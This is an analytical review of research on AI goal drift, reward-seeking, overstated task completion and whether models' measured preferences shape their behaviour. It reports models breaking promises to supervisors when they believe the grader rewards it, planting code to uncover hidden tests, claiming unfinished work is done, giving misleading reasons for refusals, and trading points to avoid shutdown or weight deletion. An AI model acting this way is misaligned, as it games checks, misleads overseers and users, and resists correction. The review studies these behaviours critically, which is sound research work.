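Goal-drift experiments test whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal when given reasons to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in which the model invested, and stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to change.

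The drift score compares this with a run without such pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. The stronger models drifted furthest from the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

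The stronger models may have been interpreting a loose instruction rather than forgetting it. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, and the relative fall was larger in the stronger models. Arike and colleagues also found that messages were most effective when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities developers train into assistants. Some of the drift may therefore have come from values the models already had, and a model that abandoned its assigned goal could still have been acting consistently on those values.

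In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and switch back to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens of text, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling stocks that no longer fit the goal than at buying new ones that did.

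Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was much lower in most cases, so text length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

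If this is right, an agent can appear to keep to its goal because its task never changes. It resists pressure at step 29 partly by repeating what it did at step 28, and its susceptibility to pressure shows only when the goal requires it to do something new.

### Drift that agents inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and five models from 2025. When the goal was profit and the prompt was clear, all five newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

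The models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from its goal, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so recovery may depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their general capability.

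The drift score in this experiment can't distinguish a model that has changed its aim from one that is slow to act on it:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. A fund with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in cash gets the same score, although it holds nothing that conflicts with its goal.

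In the hardest test, models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and ten more after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift score down to zero within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. It looks to me more like incomplete execution than a change of goal.

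In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude with reasoning. Menon and colleagues treat the failure to switch as drift, but the models that failed to switch also pursued the same aim throughout, so consistent behavior over a long task isn't enough to show that a model is tracking a goal.

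Keeping to one aim is not always desirable. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to see insured patients before uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models stuck to the goal, and most returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers think this setting was easier because the agent only had to sort a queue. They ran each experiment in this setting only five times.

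Inherited drift gives some support to Hägele and colleagues' untested suggestion that small early differences grow over a run. If a model copies what is already in its context, one bad decision makes the next more likely, and two runs that began almost identically can end far apart. Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model after a takeover. But they started the model with a long record of bad decisions, so their experiment can't show whether a single early mistake is enough to make runs diverge.

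### Siding with the grader

Goal-drift experiments test goals written in a prompt. Training can also give a model a tendency that nobody assigned, which may bias its failures in one direction. In reinforcement learning, for example, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

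Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
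3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

The documents described what each party liked but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later stages sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little from stage to stage. This makes it less likely that later stages were just better at absorbing documents.

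The next test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

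Such a model could look erratic while following a single tendency, like the coding agent that plants a backdoor only when doing so is safe. If the model held each belief on half of its runs, it would break its promise 48% of the time.

This evidence of a learned tendency comes from one training run with mostly short, simple tasks, so it doesn't show that a model would keep seeking the grader's approval through days of work. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of task, not as a fixed trait. They do cite one example from a more demanding setting, METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

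The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The rise has appeared in one production run and not in another model, which is too little evidence to say what reinforcement learning usually does.

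### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences earns high scores in many settings. If they are right, how common it becomes may depend on the variety of the training as well as the amount.

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded up to 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task can be rewarded up to 10,000 times in both cases.

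Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, but so is carefully doing what the user asked. Variety could therefore make a model's behaviour more unified without making it worse. Which strategy training reinforces would depend partly on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Arguments like this have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help test them by introducing a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

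### Seeming to succeed

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described a related tendency in everyday use. Its author, who works at an AI safety organisation, had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. They tended to skip the parts that were hardest to get right and to check. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

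One author uses "apparent-success-seeking" for models' tendency to report more success than they achieved. If these errors were random, models would sometimes claim to have done less than they had, so errors that nearly always overstate success are bias rather than variance. But an annoyed user may notice overstatement more readily than understatement. A fairer test would compare the reports with the finished work over many runs and count errors in both directions.

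Opus 4.5 tended to stop near the end of its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, often stopped at around 500,000 to 700,000. The author suspects that training rewarded finishing early or penalised models for running too long. If so, a model that loses its assigned aim late in a task can still fail predictably, because it is following a habit learned in training.

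The author suggests that most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, rather than from a coherent misaligned goal. It is often unclear whether a particular failure comes from these habits or from lack of ability. The account rests mainly on one person's experience of unusually demanding work. The author gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expected it to last on work that even experts struggle to judge.

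## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

A language model could rank outcomes consistently without ever acting on the ranking, just as a person can rank the world's flags by beauty without it affecting anything they do. People worry about AI systems with goals because they expect the systems to act on those goals. A ranking that doesn't affect what the model does is therefore weak evidence of a goal, no matter how well a utility function fits it.

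Most of the evidence so far comes from asking models to choose. The largest models' free-form answers usually name the option with the highest utility, and Wang and colleagues had models choose tasks that they then performed. A goal should also affect what a model does when nobody asks it to choose, such as how hard it works when success would bring about something it ranks highly.

### Offering models an outcome they prefer

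Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in June 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the small open model Qwen3.5 9B. The experiment had three steps:

1. They measured each model's utilities with forced choices and a Thurstone model, as in the 2025 study. The outcomes were political policies and saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.
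2. They asked the model for a piece of writing and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges chose its entry as the best. The model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The writing tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.
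3. Three other models compared the two versions without knowing what was at stake, and the majority decided.

The stakes often differed greatly. One version might save 1,000 people from a terminal illness and the other only one person.

The researchers also ran three comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

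| Comparison | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Outcomes the model preferred made no detectable difference to its writing. Urging the model to try harder or calling it world-class improved its writing. Harmful outcomes, such as funding research into bioweapons, made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed refusals.

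Zhou and Ackerman emphasise that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from preferred outcomes. This is less informative than the overall average, because the judges tied on more than half the pairs, leaving about 138 decided pairs per combination. After correction for 28 tests, the preferred side had to win roughly 64% of those to count as a reliable benefit, so a modest effect in one model could easily go unnoticed. The overall average suggests that any effect across all the models is small. Even the top of its interval, 53.6%, is far below the 76.8% that a few sentences of encouragement produced.

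The text shows the same difference. The researchers tracked 59 features of the writing, such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument. Urging the model to try harder moved 88% of them in the direction the judges liked, while offering it an outcome it preferred moved 53%, about what chance would produce.

### Could the models have done better?

A good objection to using standard exams is that incentives can't improve the work of a model already performing as well as it can. In initial trials on science, mathematics and programming tests, even urging models to do their best didn't raise their scores. It is therefore unsurprising that scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were similar across conditions. Models solved 57.7% of problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none at stake.

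The objection doesn't apply to the writing tasks, because encouragement improved the writing. Zhou and Ackerman also compared entries written for preferred outcomes with the ordinary entries that had lost to entries written with encouragement. The entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time, so the models could have written better but didn't.

### Did the models believe the offer?

A model may realise that no sponsor exists. The researchers respond that harmful outcomes in similar prompts did change the writing, so the models were not ignoring that part of the text. They add that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning, and that letting them reason before writing essays didn't produce an effect.

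The first answer is only partly convincing. Developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, so a model may hold back when they are mentioned, even if it considers the story fictional. A model probably has to take the offer more seriously to work harder to save 1,000 people.

Most of the comparisons were also between two good outcomes. Saving one jellyfish is less valuable than saving 60 people, but a model has no reason to sabotage an essay that would save a jellyfish. The exception was policies, where the lowest-ranked included a national abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty. Across all the pairs, a larger gap in utility didn't reliably increase the preferred side's chance of winning, but in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. The researchers traced this to the policy pairs, where models seemed to write worse for policies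 they ranked low, but not better for those they ranked high. A measured preference may therefore make a model hold back without making it try harder.

### Has training broken the link?

Post-training rewards assistants for good work regardless of how the user plans to use it. This could stop a model's preferences from affecting its effort, even if they did before. Nobody has repeated the experiment on base models, so the existing results can't show whether post-training removed this effect or it never existed.

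The cause may not matter much for deciding whether to worry about today's assistants, because either way the preferences don't affect the quality of this work, but it matters for predicting what models do in other situations. A conscientious surgeon operates equally carefully on patients of every political party but still votes according to political preference. A model might likewise have learned that effort should not depend on who benefits, while its preferences still influence decisions that it treats as its own to make. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support this for writing quality but not for other behaviour.

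They didn't test whether the effect grows with capability, and they left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. The utility fit for Qwen3.5 9B was about as good as for the other six models, so the seven also differ too little in coherence to show whether more coherent preferences have more influence.

### Advice and refusals

Preferences can affect behaviour more when a user asks for advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied five unnamed frontier models in February 2026. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then asked it in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to.

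The models tended to recommend the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between their preference and recommendation rankings. When a model divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with its preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

This affects users, who may not know that the advice follows the model's own ranking. But it is weaker evidence that the ranking drives behaviour, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same general impression of which causes are good. The model was also told that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to give its own opinion.

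The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. This fits the policy results in the writing experiment, where only low-ranked outcomes had an effect. But safety training could produce both results if it teaches models to be wary of controversial causes and to rank them low.

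Slama and colleagues then tested whether preferences affected performance. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark and told them that correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to be slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

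Some models also refused to answer these questions, and the reasons they gave could be misleading. One refused more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low, and in those cases it was more likely to say that answering would be cheating. Answering would have been equally unfair whoever received the money, so the model's explanation left out the recipient's effect on its decision.

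On longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking, the researchers found no effect in any model. These tests used only the five most and five least preferred recipients, with five runs of each task. That is enough to detect a large difference, but not one of less than one percentage point, as on BoolQ.

Slama and colleagues chose these tests out of concern about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, but they note that they didn't measure it. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results reflect quick responses more than plans. The models are anonymous, so readers can't compare the results with the models' capability. The researchers leave open whether larger models' more coherent preferences will have more influence on what those models do.

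### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

Another way to test a preference is to see whether a model will give something up for it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The instructions told the models to maximise points, but in five versions of the game choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as being shut down or losing computing power. The penalty ranged from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable), and the researchers asked 50 times at each level. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

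A model with a preference against being shut down should take the three points when the shutdown is short and give them up when it is long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly when taking the points risked deletion of its weights. It took them until the chance of deletion reached 50%, then stopped. Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up at any chance of deletion, but the other penalties mostly didn't affect its choices.

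The researchers classified 5 of the 48 combinations of model and cost as coherent, 17 as showing weak trade-offs and 26 as showing no trade-off. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

The count of five is probably too low, because a model counted as coherent only if its choices changed in the same direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, chance alone will often cause a small reversal. A model whose true rate of choosing 3 fell evenly from 100% to 0% over the ten steps would fail this condition more than half the time. Sonnet 4.5's choices about losing capabilities ranged from 0% to 100%, with a very strong overall trend, but the researchers classified them as weak because the curve wasn't smooth enough.

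The 26 cases without a trade-off don't necessarily show incoherence either. A model that takes three points at every level may be following the instruction to maximise points, or may not mind being shut down. As with the flat curves in the ladder experiment, choices that stay the same across levels are consistent with a single ranking. They do count against the idea that these models strongly want to survive or avoid oversight, at least in a game where the threats aren't real.

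Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only for a strategic reason, that it would stop them from earning points later. They told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, so strategy doesn't explain them. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the strategic explanation. However, they had collected only ten answers per level instead of 50, so even an unchanged effect would have had a p-value of about 0.06.

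The table shows how many of the six versions of the game produced any trade-off, and how many produced one the researchers considered coherent.

| Model | Any trade-off | Coherent trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 2 |

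The oldest models responded least, but GPT-5 made fewer trade-offs than the less capable GPT-4o. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because a more capable model may better follow the instruction to maximise points.

### Preferences inferred from medical decisions

Researchers can also work out what preferences would explain a model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026) for diagnoses of heart disease and diabetes, and for fever and crying in children. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

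The researchers then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed diagnosis and a deferral that best explained the decisions. For example, the penalties might be 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the best decision is to defer, at 0.5. If the probability is 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, and diagnosing becomes the best decision.

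The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability estimate in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
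| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are substantially but imperfectly consistent, and that they describe their own priorities poorly. The models' reports usually exaggerated how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed diagnosis than to avoiding a false alarm.

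The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. Consistency was also easy to achieve in some settings, where the models almost always deferred. A low cost of deferral explains that without any careful weighing of risks. But even allowing for this, the self-reports are poor. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose among three possible decisions, and the costs it reported predicted its choice less than a quarter of the time.

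Including a probability in the prompt made the models' decisions more consistent, but it also changed the preferences those decisions implied. The models deferred less, as if deferral carried a larger penalty, even though the patients were the same. The fitted penalties therefore describe how a model behaves with a particular prompt, and may not describe a stable set of priorities.

The original fitted costs still partly predicted how much the models' decisions would improve when the researchers told the models which costs to use (r = 0.56). The models usually moved towards the costs they had been given, but often went too far or not far enough, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

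Four configurations are too few to establish a trend with capability, but the two versions of GPT-5 allow a comparison of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, the model described its own priorities much better, and the fitted costs explained its decisions less well. Together, these changes shrank the gap between the first two columns from 58 percentage points to about 17. Llama 4 Scout has the smallest gap, about 7 points, mainly because even the fitted costs explained its decisions poorly.

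### Principles and particular cases

Several researchers have compared the principles a model endorses with the choices it makes in detailed scenarios, and they call these choices revealed preferences. The choices have no consequences either, so they are still stated preferences under Wang and colleagues' stricter definition. The comparison shows whether a model applies the principles it endorses to particular cases.

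In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions and then put them in specific situations. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people instead of one, it let the five die. The researchers compared the share of general answers that endorsed a principle with the share of choices that followed it. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

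Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model played Kate, was given her income and had to choose between David and Jason. A model can have one view about people in general and another about what Kate would do. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, criticises this kind of role-play, and also objects to treating a choice between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias when the model has to pick one. Gu and colleagues tested only one model from each company, so their results can't show whether the gap depends on size.

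In a larger study from January 2026, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, including Nottingham, asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. They compared the resulting ranking of 16 values with one based on 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported some values over others.

Agreement between the rankings depended heavily on whether models could answer "equal" or "it depends". When the researchers allowed these answers to the general questions and left them out of the ranking, agreement increased in most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Some of the apparent gap between principles and choices therefore comes from forcing models to choose between values they would otherwise rate as equally important.

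When the researchers also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below in many models. Many of those models gave neutral answers to most dilemmas, which left too few clear choices to rank 16 values reliably, so the low agreement doesn't show that they act against their principles. Mahajan and colleagues also cite evidence that models give more weight to personal values and less to protective ones when they can answer freely, so the answer format can change the ranking as well as make it less reliable.

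The researchers then tried to close the gap by instructing each model to follow its own ranking as a strict order of priority. Agreement often fell, and fell consistently in Claude models. The instruction required a model to favor the higher-ranked value in every conflict, even when little was at stake for that value. A model may rank privacy above creativity in general and still accept a trivial loss of privacy for a large creative benefit, so a strict order may be a poor summary of how it weighs the two.

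Measured preferences may also predict behaviour better when the questions are more specific. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that earlier studies often tried to predict models' behaviour from broad personality traits, which are weak predictors of specific behaviour in people too. Asking people whether they intend to do a particular thing predicts their behaviour considerably better. This could help explain why models' preferences among recipients predicted their donation advice so well, while their rankings of abstract values predicted their choices in dilemmas less well.

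Even a specific question doesn't guarantee a good prediction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how they would play the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for and strategy can't explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models made for themselves.

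Of these studies, only the one by Mahajan and colleagues directly tested whether the gap narrows as models become more capable. They had capability scores for 16 of the models they studied, from an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between capability and agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| General questions only | 0.58 | 0.02 |
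| General questions and dilemmas | −0.04 | 0.88 |

The middle row suggests that more capable models apply their principles more consistently. But this is the best of three results, and its p-value of 0.02 is just above the 0.017 threshold that corrects for three tests. The correlation also falls to 0.42 (p = 0.11) when it is calculated from the scores instead of their order. More capable models may just be better at recognising which general questions deserve a neutral answer, which would bring the two rankings closer together even if the models' values had no more influence on their choices.
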